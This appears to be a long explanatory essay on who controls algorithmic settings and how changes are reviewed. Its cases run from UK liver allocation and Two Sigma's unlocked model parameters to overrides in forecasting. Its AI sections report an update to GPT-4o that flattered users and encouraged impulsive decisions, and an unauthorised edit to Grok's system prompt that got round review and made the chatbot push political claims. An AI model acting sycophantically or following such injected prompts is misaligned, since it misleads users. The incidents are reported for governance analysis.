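NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which manages organ donation in the UK, faces a dispute over how it allocates livers. Since March 2018 it has used the Transplant Benefit Score to offer livers from donors who died of brain injury to named patients across the country. For each available liver, the score compares each patient's predicted survival over five years with and without the transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

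People dispute the five-year limit. Suppose one patient, aged 30, would live three years without a transplant and 40 with one, while another, aged 62, would live one year without and 15 with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 37 years and the older one 14. If the calculation stops after five years, the younger patient gains two years and the older one four, so the older patient comes first.

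A patient group warned of this effect in 2015, before the scheme began. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because they lacked data on longer follow-up. They also point out that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the predicted survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups. This prediction therefore barely affects the ranking, and the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a new liver.

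The score's defenders also have evidence. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplants did not get worse. Later results are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme. That share has since varied between 6% and 12%, over a period that includes the pandemic.

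A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. In response to similar claims about people under 40, NHSBT said that 133 patients aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. Those figures disprove the claim that young patients could not get a liver through the score, but they don't show whether a young patient waits longer than an equally ill older one.

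The argument about five years reflects a more basic one about what the scheme is for. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible aims. Livers could go to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest afterwards, or to those who would gain the most extra life. A different patient would come first under each aim, and NHSBT chose the third aim.

There is a procedure for settling this dispute. The Liver Advisory Group writes the allocation policy, and a clinical audit group now approves such policies, according to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) by NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT). NHSBT's senior managers make the final decisions. NHSBT's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, which appears to be an older version of the advisory group's rules, gives one vote to each transplant centre and one to a representative for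 children. With seven centres, that makes eight votes, and the chair breaks a tie. Patients had no vote under those rules, but NHSBT has since recruited patient partners, and the groups cannot hold a valid meeting without them.

NHSBT has corrected parts of the score. In October 2022 it updated the estimates behind the score, after finding that patients with cancer rarely received livers through it, and in May 2023 it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero. The five-year horizon was still in dispute in April 2025, when seven patient organisations issued a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked for the score to give more weight to years of life beyond five and to count quality of life, and quoted patients who said that on the waiting list they had been existing rather than living.

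A review committee largely agreed with them, according to *NLOS*, a response by PSC Support. PSC Support is the charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. The committee's draft report recommended a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life, no unadjusted use of age and a way for patients to appeal. The charity was "deeply concerned" by another point in the draft, in effect that NHSBT had still not made some changes it had agreed to more than five years earlier.

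Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written some of the published criticism of the score. At the start of 2026, more than ten years after the patient group's warning, NHSBT had a plan to replace the score but had not yet done so.

NHSBT can change simpler rules faster. After pressure from doctors and families, it announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). The old rule put children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. Moving a group up a queue is probably easier than rebuilding a statistical score, but public pressure favours patients whose families can attract attention.

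### Ways of settling a dispute

Stating how much worse one kind of error is than another is a good place to start, because it can narrow the disagreement. Alerting on the middle group is worthwhile if and only if a missed case is worse than nine false alarms, so the two hospital departments only need to settle that question, not agree on a number between 4 and 19. They may also find that they disagree about a fact they can check in past records, such as how quickly nurses notice a patient without an alert. The liver dispute is harder to narrow this way because the parties want to count different things.

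With separate settings, the departments do not need to agree. If the software allowed it, the first department could use 5% and the second 20%, for a total cost of 506 + 196 = 702. With a shared threshold, the total is 802 at 5% and 902 at 20%. Separate settings work if each department's errors affect only that department. If one rapid response team answers every alert, the first department's false alarms take the team's time away from the second department's patients, and the departments end up arguing about the team instead.

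The UK has a version of separate settings for allocating donated livers. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, about half of the total, go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some patients because it lets doctors partly make up for those patients' disadvantage under the national score. It wants NHSBT to keep the arrangement until a revised scheme has proved fair. However, a patient's chances can then depend on which centre they attend.

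When the parties must share a setting, it is quickest to have one person decide. That person should be accountable for both kinds of error, and is usually the nearest manager to whom both sides report. The Zillow allegations illustrate the danger of leaving the decision to people whose job is to increase volume. A manager that senior may know little about the details, but can ask each side to show what its preferred value would do.

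A committee is slower, and makes most sense where no individual could decide with much legitimacy, as in liver allocation. It needs a voting rule and a deadline. The Liver Advisory Group has a casting vote to prevent ties, but changes that NHSBT had agreed were still delayed for years, so the deadline should cover getting the software working as well as holding the vote. The committee should also decide in advance what happens if it misses the deadline. At Brigham, an alert stays in use unless somebody persuades a committee to remove it. If rarely accepted alerts expired unless a committee renewed them, the people who wanted to keep an alert would have to make the case for it. Alerts for rare but deadly events would need an exemption, since they might be rarely accepted only because the events are rare.

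### Disputes worth leaving open

Settling a dispute quickly can also hide a problem that the complaint would have exposed. NHSBT could have answered the patient group in 2015 by adding points for younger patients. That might have ended the argument about age, but the score would still have measured need while being presented as a measure of benefit. Because critics kept asking why young patients scored so low, people examined more closely how the score worked, and the review eventually proposed a different basis for it.

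Narayanan and colleagues give a reason to be wary of easy agreement. They think algorithms help committees reach consensus partly because a calculation hides the moral choices inside it. Nobody would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking alcohol, but a committee can approve a survival-prediction model with little discussion of whom it favours. On this view, an argument about a setting is sometimes an organisation's first real debate about its aims. Brigham's disagreement over what makes an alert successful may be another example, since tuning thresholds won't help much while one group ignores whether the alerts change patients' care.

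But a long debate can harm patients. Narayanan and colleagues mention that public participation in developing a US kidney allocation algorithm uncovered flaws its developers had missed. Development took a decade, and a far worse system stayed in use throughout. While the debate about aims continues, an organisation can appoint someone to choose an interim value, record who objected and why, and set a date to review the results.

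## Who may change a setting, and how changes are checked

Choosing an interim value achieves little if either side can change it back. Change control prevents this by setting rules for who may alter a setting, who approves and tests the change, and how staff record and reverse it. Most of the steps are simple, but large and technically skilled companies have left some of them out.

### From request to reversal

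Suppose the nurses at the hypothetical hospital are tired of false alarms and want the alert threshold to go up from 5% to 20%. A careful hospital would handle the request in eight steps, each of which catches a different kind of failure:

1. Only the owner and a deputy can edit the threshold in the live system. This stops accidental edits, and deliberate ones by people with something to gain.
2. The nurses write down why they want the change and what they expect from it, which is 180 fewer false alarms and 20 more missed cases per 1,000 patients. Writing this down exposes a request that considers only one kind of error.
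3. Somebody who did not ask for the change approves or refuses it. A second person may see a misjudgement that the first can't, and has less reason to ignore it.
4. An analyst runs the new threshold on last month's scores. This catches a change that does something other than what the request describes. If the software expects a percentage and somebody types 0.2 instead of 20, the test will show an alert for every patient.
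5. One ward uses the new threshold before the others. Old data can't reveal how people will react, for example whether nurses check patients less often because they assume the software is watching.
6. The software logs the old value, the new value, the time and the names of the people involved. A log prevents nothing, but without one it can take weeks to discover that anybody changed anything. It should be automatic, because people forget to fill in logs by hand.
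7. The owner compares the results with the figures in the request. This catches mistakes that got past everyone else, and it will also catch drift later on.
8. The hospital keeps the old value ready and knows how to restore it. Staff should practise this, since a hurried reversal can make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

A trial on one ward can also mislead if the ward is small. With 100 patients, the hospital should expect 1.4 missed cases at the old threshold and 3.4 at the new one. But the chance of at most one missed case at the new threshold is about one in seven, and the change would then look harmless. With 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are 14 and 34, which are hard to confuse. A gradual release therefore has to last long enough, or include enough people, for the feared harm to show up.

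The procedure also depends on different people doing different steps. If one analyst requests, tests and approves a change, every step is complete on paper, but nobody else has checked it.

### Two Sigma's unlocked parameters

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that manages more than $60 billion and uses computer models to forecast prices and decide what to buy and sell for its clients. In January 2025 the SEC issued an order about how the firm had controlled those models, and Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings.

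According to the order, the firm locked the code of its live models, so modellers could not rewrite them after approval. But the models' parameters were in a separate database that many staff could edit. Changing a parameter can alter a model's forecasts as much as rewriting the code, so the lock protected only part of what the firm had approved.

Staff warned of this from March 2019 onwards but could not agree on a fix. The order treats this as a failure to deal with a known risk, and it was also an unsettled dispute. Modellers presumably had good reasons to want quick access to their parameters, while anyone responsible for risk would have wanted the database locked. The database stayed open until someone decided between them.

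In June 2022 the firm introduced a ticket system for parameter changes. A modeller filed a request and the system carried it out, but nobody else reviewed or approved the change. The tickets would have produced a useful record of requests. But a system like this may be worse than an open database in one respect, because a manager who hears that every change needs a ticket could easily assume that somebody reads the tickets.

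One modeller changed 14 live models, and the SEC has since sued a former employee, Jian Wu, over the changes (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). Wu allegedly made them between November 2021 and August 2023, so they started more than two and a half years after the first warnings and continued for about 14 months after the ticket system began. The SEC also alleges that he told the firm his models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them largely replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

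Copied forecasts matter because a fund that combines several models relies on their errors partly cancelling out. Suppose two models each lead a fund to take a position of the same size and risk, σ. If ρ is the correlation between the two results, the combined risk is:

Combined risk = σ × √(2 + 2ρ)

If the models are independent, ρ is 0 and the combined risk is about 1.4σ. If one copies the other without the fund managers' knowledge, ρ is 1 and the combined risk is 2σ, about 41% more than the managers think.

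The extra risk from the changes earned some funds more than 400 million dollars and lost others about 165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. The case suggests that monitoring results is not enough, because a manager looking only at total profit would have seen a gain of more than 235 million dollars and no reason to investigate. The clients' investments still differed from the strategy the firm intended, and those who lost money did not benefit from the others' gains. A much simpler check would have compared each live parameter with its approved value every night and reported any difference.

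Federal prosecutors have also charged Wu, and *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, summarises the indictment. Prosecutors allege that he tested his models on data that misrepresented how well they would perform once approved, which is a good argument for having someone other than the developer run the tests. They also allege that when the firm uncovered the scheme, he changed parameters again to hide what he had done. If so, the firm had not yet cut off his access. Prosecutors say the scheme inflated his 2022 pay, which was about 23 million dollars.

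The allegations about what Wu did and why remain unproven. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025, and Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025) reports that he is believed to have returned to China. As of 2026, neither the criminal case nor the SEC's lawsuit appears to have produced a ruling.

### Direct and exclusive control

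US law specifies who may change one group of settings. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to a stock exchange or similar trading venue, for themselves or for customers. These brokers must have automatic limits that block orders when a customer's total exposure gets too high, or when an order's size or price suggests a mistake. The limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

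SEC staff state in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the broker must be able to monitor the limits directly, and that nobody else may be able to adjust them in real time. If a broker lets a hedge fund trade up to 50 million dollars a day and the fund has nearly reached that by two in the afternoon, the fund can ask for 80 million, but only the broker can raise the limit. This matters because the fund earns the profit if the extra trades go well, while the broker may have to cover the loss if the fund can't pay.

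Instead of building the controls itself, the broker can use software from an exchange or another supplier, provided that the supplier is independent of the customer and the broker keeps exclusive control. The broker must also check for itself that the software works. The one exception in the rule is that a broker may sign over certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker and knows the ultimate client better. This exception doesn't cover the financial limits, and the first broker remains ultimately responsible for the checks it hands over.

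The rule does not set the level of a limit. SEC staff leave that to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", but they expect the broker to be able to show why it chose a particular amount, how the limit reduces its exposure and how it checks that the amount is still appropriate. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. This resembles the inventory entry for an important setting, which also has a value, a reason and a review, but here a regulator can ask to see it.

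FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers under the SEC, has found brokers that let a trading venue set the limits for their bond orders. Some of them were unsure what their own limits were, according to FINRA's *Market Access*. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* also says that a limit raised temporarily should go back to its earlier value afterwards. If the hedge fund gets its 80 million for one busy afternoon and nobody lowers the limit again, the broker has in effect made permanent a change it considered only for a day.

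The rule gives exclusive control to a firm, so it does less to settle who inside the firm may change a limit. Brokers must restrict their trading systems to authorised people, but a broker could comply and still authorise a trader to raise the limit on their own desk. The rule also applies to orders, not to the models that generate them. Such limits might well have missed the changes at Two Sigma, because a badly diversified portfolio can be built entirely from orders of normal size.

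### Grok's system prompt

At an AI laboratory, the settings include system prompts, product defaults and reward signals. A reward signal is a score that developers give a model's answers in training to make high-scoring answers more likely. People choose the signals and how much weight each one gets. These settings can affect hundreds of millions of conversations, and a system prompt is ordinary text that an employee can edit in a few seconds.

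On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that nobody had authorised the edit, which instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the person who made the edit had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes.

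So xAI had people who could approve a change but could not reliably block one. The statement doesn't explain how anyone could get round the review, identify who did so, or give the exact wording of the new text. Grok generated a reply that blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's reply is not evidence of who edited its prompt.

It was also the second such incident in about three months. In February, Grok briefly censored some sources, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Whatever the company did after February evidently didn't stop someone from bypassing the review in May.

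After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began to publish the prompts, which included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to blindly defer to mainstream media, according to Newsday. Publication lets outsiders notice a bad edit and probably discourages some employees from making one, but outsiders see a prompt only once it exists and have no power to stop it. xAI later had to reverse other prompt changes after Grok gave racist answers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

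### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

OpenAI had a more serious review process and followed it, but still released an update that it withdrew within days. The update, a new version of the GPT-4o model, went out to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

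OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This could have happened without anyone lowering that signal's weight. For example, if one signal provides all of a score and somebody adds another that counts just as much, the first now provides half.

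Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI then had to choose between the measurements and the testers' unease. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers could raise a doubt but couldn't block a launch. Some safety tests could block one, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress than to stop a release.

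The A/B test is the most instructive part because OpenAI did what a gradual release is supposed to involve, trying the model on real users and looking at the results. But the users' approval was part of what had gone wrong. If a model learns to please people, measuring their approval will make the fault look like an improvement. More users or a longer trial would not have helped unless OpenAI had also measured something besides approval.

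The company handled the reversal better. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was quick, so it gave the company time to do this, whereas nobody can quickly remove a reward signal's effects from a model that has already learned from it.

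OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block future launches, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. In its account, the company was candid about the mistake but did not identify who made the decision or who would make it next time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also observed that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users and said it wanted to give people more control. That would help with matters of taste, such as how chatty ChatGPT should be, but it would do less to address sycophancy, because the people most likely to choose a flattering chatbot may be the ones it harms.

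*OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after its researchers raised safety concerns. This is some evidence that a launch could be blocked by then, but the source is a machine-produced brief on how 15 outlets covered the news, so it offers little evidence about who had the authority to stop the launch.

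### Changed defaults at Anthropic

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | What it had passed first | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Tests showing slightly worse answers and much shorter waits | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
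| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | Several human and automated code reviews, and several kinds of test | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| A line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers | Several weeks of internal testing | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The first change deliberately traded some answer quality for speed. It lowered the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium, because some users had waited so long on high that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic told users about the new default and made it easier to switch back, but most of them stayed on medium. That was poor evidence that medium was the right default, because most people leave a default alone whatever it is. Users were complaining at the same time, and Anthropic eventually decided that they would rather have better answers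 by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

The third change told the model, among other things, to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Before the launch, Anthropic tested the prompt as a whole and found no harm. Afterwards its engineers removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop in performance from this line, so they removed it. OpenAI had tested changes to GPT-4o separately and missed their combined effect, so thorough testing seems to require testing changes both separately and together.

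The changes overlapped, which slowed the investigation. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. A complete log of recent changes would narrow such a search, but changing fewer things at once makes the cause even easier to find.

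Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever somebody changes the Claude Code system prompt, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Changes that might make answers worse will get a waiting period and a gradual release, and more staff will use the same version as the public. Like OpenAI, Anthropic writes "we" throughout, so readers can't tell who approved the lower default or who could have refused it.

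### How a reward signal spread goblins

Reward signals are harder to control than prompts because their effects can appear where nobody thought to look. OpenAI found an unusually harmless example in its own models, which had started to mention goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

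ChatGPT offered several personalities, and one of them, called Nerdy, produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI compared training answers that contained the creatures with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality was meant to encourage only playful language, but it favoured the answers with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

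The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. Developers applied the reward only when that prompt was present, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, went into later training data and reinforced the habit. Whoever owned the Nerdy reward signal could have reviewed every Nerdy response and still missed the effect on other responses, much as one department can miss a problem it causes in another.

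OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and ended up with the same habit. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its programming agent, to suppress the creatures, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. A company can restore a prompt in minutes, but it may have to wait for the next model to undo the effects of a reward signal, so it has good reason to review reward signals more strictly before training starts.

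### What slow approval costs

Every check takes time, and a wrong setting does harm while people wait for permission to correct it, as with the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital that took months to change. An organisation can compare this cost with the benefit of review. Suppose reviewers stop every bad change and approve every good one. Then a review is worth having when:

b × H > (1 − b) × c × d

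Here b is the share of proposed changes that are bad, H is the harm a bad change would do before somebody noticed and reversed it, c is the harm a good change would prevent each week, and d is the length of the review in weeks.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at the hypothetical hospital each week, and somebody proposes to raise the risk score's threshold from 5% to 20%. If a new treatment has cut the middle group's true risk to 3%, the change prevents harm equal to 80 false alarms a week. If their risk is still 10%, the change does harm equal to 200 false alarms a week because of the extra missed cases. The reviewer has to find out which is true. Suppose also that one such proposal in ten is bad, and that a bad one would last ten weeks without a review, so H is 10 × 200 = 2,000. The review then prevents harm of 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 on average, while each week of waiting does harm of 0.9 × 80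 = 72 on average because it delays good changes. The review is therefore worth having if it takes less than about 2.8 weeks, and one that takes two months does more harm than having none.

Better monitoring shortens the time a review can take and still be worthwhile. If the hospital would notice and reverse a bad change within two weeks, H falls to 400 and the review is worth having only if it takes less than about four days. Organisations that can detect and undo mistakes quickly can therefore approve changes quickly. This doesn't work where the harm is immediate or permanent. Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes, so a slow reversal would have been unacceptable even with a monitoring team.

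The amount of checking should therefore depend on the setting. An engineer can change a memory limit alone if the software logs the change, because the worst result is a failed job that somebody restarts. Changing an alert threshold should require review by a second person and a short trial. Changing a reward signal should require more checking than that, since reversing the change may mean training another model.

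If the official route is too slow, people will look for a way around it, such as borrowing the password of a colleague who can edit the setting, and the log will then show the wrong name. It is not known whether impatience contributed to the edit at xAI. But if people can bypass a review, they will be most tempted to do so when they think a change is urgent, which is also when they are most likely to make a mistake.

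An emergency route deals with part of this. It could let the owner, acting alone and at any hour, pause the system or restore an earlier approved value, as long as a second person reviews the change the next day. A new value would still need approval in advance. Any emergency value should expire after a few days unless someone renews it, for the same reason that FINRA wants temporary limits to revert. The organisation should also count how often people use the emergency route. If half of all changes go through it, the normal route is probably too slow.

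## What competent oversight requires

An owner who pauses a system has to know that something is wrong, and whoever reviews the change has to be able to judge it. Both need knowledge of the system and the work it serves, authority to change or stop it, time to examine it properly, and information about its results. Knowledge, authority and information match three of Leveson's conditions for control. Time is an additional requirement, and it is easy to overlook because a policy can name a competent person without mentioning how many other jobs that person has.

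### An overseer with 400 held payments

Suppose a bank's algorithm holds card payments that look fraudulent, and one employee oversees it. A foreign website starts selling tickets for a popular concert tour. In one day the algorithm holds 400 payments to the website, of which 380 are genuine. An overseer who met all four requirements would see from customers' replies that nearly all the payments were genuine, work out why, raise the threshold for holding payments to that website and release the payments by lunchtime.

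An overseer who lacks knowledge might see 400 suspicious payments to one foreign website, mistake them for fraud and lower the threshold, which would make the algorithm hold even more payments. A statistician who understands the model could make the same mistake if they had never heard of the tour that explains the payments. An overseer without authority may understand the problem by ten o'clock but can only email a committee that meets next month.

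If the bank expects a separate decision on every payment, an overseer working an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The overseer will probably work through the queue without asking why it is so long. Unless someone reports which payments turned out to be genuine, even a skilled overseer with enough time can't tell how good their decisions were.

The information needed to check an algorithm's results can be missing from the start. *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability* (Kanellopoulos, 2018) assesses a large financial institution that sorted users of its banking platforms by digital literacy, to offer the more literate ones advanced functions. The institution fully controlled the data it used, but it had no examples of customers whose literacy someone had already judged, so it couldn't tell whether the algorithm had sorted people correctly. Nor was anyone responsible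 for making sure the algorithm worked. This was a single case, assessed by questioning experts, but any organisation could quickly check whether it has the same gap.

Overseers are short of time more often than it seems, because automation increases the number of decisions. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe a British retailer whose four forecasters were responsible for more than 26,000 sales forecasts a week. In a 40-hour week, they would have had about 22 seconds for each. They adjusted about 8% of them. Adensamer and colleagues add that employers often expect staff to decide faster once they have an algorithm, but also to check its suggestions.

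### Article 26 and effective challenge

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or assess people for credit. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

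The article's description of the overseer covers knowledge and authority but does not mention time or results, although "support" could include both. The organisation must also monitor how the system operates, but someone other than the overseer can do this. A bank could therefore send a well-qualified employee on a course, give them the power to release payments, assign them 400 payments a day to review, and reasonably argue that it had complied.

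In the United States, the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance for banks describes "effective challenge" as critical review of a model by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence "to effect any change". Standing is slightly weaker than authority, because a respected reviewer may have to persuade someone else to act.

An owner can't be fully independent, so independence is not among the four requirements. Someone who chose a threshold last year has an incentive to think it was a good choice, so an important setting needs a reviewer as well as an owner. Under the guidance, the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on the reviewer's place in the organisation, so a small bank could have a knowledgeable colleague from another team do it.

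The guidance is stronger than Article 26 on information. Under it, banks should compare a model's outputs with what happened, and where a model depends heavily on expert judgement, the comparison should test the judgement too. A bank that applied the same idea to overrides would count how often they were right. Few of the policies that call for human oversight are based on such a count, although several companies have made one.

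### When overrides help and when they hurt

People can improve on an algorithm's decisions when they have information it lacks, for example about a new product with little sales history. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose software recommended which products to remove from which stores. The retailer's merchants could overrule a recommendation and keep the product on the shelves. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants' decision in the rest.

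The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. With a growing product, a merchant might know something the sales figures don't yet show, such as that a popular car is reaching the age at which a part wears out. With an old product, the data already contain most of what the merchant knows, and reluctance to give up a familiar item may matter more.

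Optimism is another source of harm. Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain, whose staff adjusted an average of 75% of the software's forecasts. Excluding those at the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. But more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, because sales were below the software's original forecast. If the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

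The forecasters usually had a reason for their adjustments, which was part of the problem, because people can find a story for almost any movement in a graph, including a random one. A forecaster might explain a rise in sales by saying that customers were stocking up before a price increase, then point to interest rates to explain why the same thing had not happened a year earlier. Large adjustments worked better than small ones, probably because a large change takes some nerve and people tend to make one only when they have good information. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that small adjustments often made forecasts worse.

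Later evidence is no more favourable to human adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. They found little sign that forecasters made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. Forecasters seemed instead to respond to cues that had little to do with future sales.

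Overrides can also fail because people have to simplify. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts separately for each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can replace these with a larger discount, but they choose the same one for every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked some of these changes without telling the managers.

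| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changes blocked | Those in the worse half, according to the company's own forecasts | All |
| Products | About 33,000 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect on revenue | Down 60% | Down 38% where managers had changed the price |
| Effect on profit | Up 237% | No significant change |

The 237% is probably so large because average profit on these products was close to zero, but the direction is clear. The second experiment shows that abolishing all overrides would have been a mistake. Huelden and colleagues divided the managers' changes by predicted quality and found that blocking the half predicted to be better reduced profits. The managers' knowledge of fashion was useful for some products but not others, and the company could roughly predict which.

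There are reasons for caution, since three of the four researchers worked for Zalando and two weeks is a short time in fashion. Unsold clothes lose value at the end of the season, so some of the extra profit from blocking discounts may have come at the expense of profit in later weeks.

### An experiment with forecast inputs

The most favourable result for human judgement comes from a retailer that let people adjust an algorithm's inputs but left the final decision to the algorithm. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes an experiment at a spare parts chain that compared full automation with letting merchants adjust the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. The adjustments increased profits by 4.92% on average.

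The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. About 97% of the gain came from the fifth of products with the highest total margins, and the merchants did especially well with growing products. For some low-margin products, their adjustments reduced profits. The merchants may have taken more care where more money was at stake, which would suggest giving them fewer products and more time for each.

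Kesavan and colleagues also show how much a person has to know before an adjustment helps. Call the algorithm's error ε and the merchant's adjustment η. The spread of the errors after the adjustment is:

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

Every adjustment adds some noise, which is Var(η). It helps only if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, which makes the covariance negative. The covariance also has to be negative enough to outweigh the noise:

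Cov(ε, η) < −½ Var(η)

In the experiment, the merchants added a variance of about 2,361, so the covariance had to be below about −1,181 for the variance of the errors to fall. It was −2,065, and the variance of the errors fell by about 1,768. Someone with useful but weak information that the algorithm lacked could still fail this test and make the forecasts worse.

Kesavan and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts don't always increase profits. If an overseer's only regular report is on accuracy, the company could end up encouraging adjustments that lose money.

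### Letting people adjust an output slightly

Companies also allow overrides because staff may otherwise refuse to use the algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well American high school students had done in a maths test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

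The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a second study, 47% of participants chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could, whether the limit on changes was 10, 5 or only 2 percentiles.

In a third study, with 818 participants, people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were wrong by 17.90 percentiles on average, compared with 20.25 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.50 for those who relied on their own judgement. People who used the model unchanged were wrong by 18.20, which is not significantly different from 17.90. The small adjustments therefore did not make the model noticeably better, but they were useful because people were more willing to use a model they could adjust.

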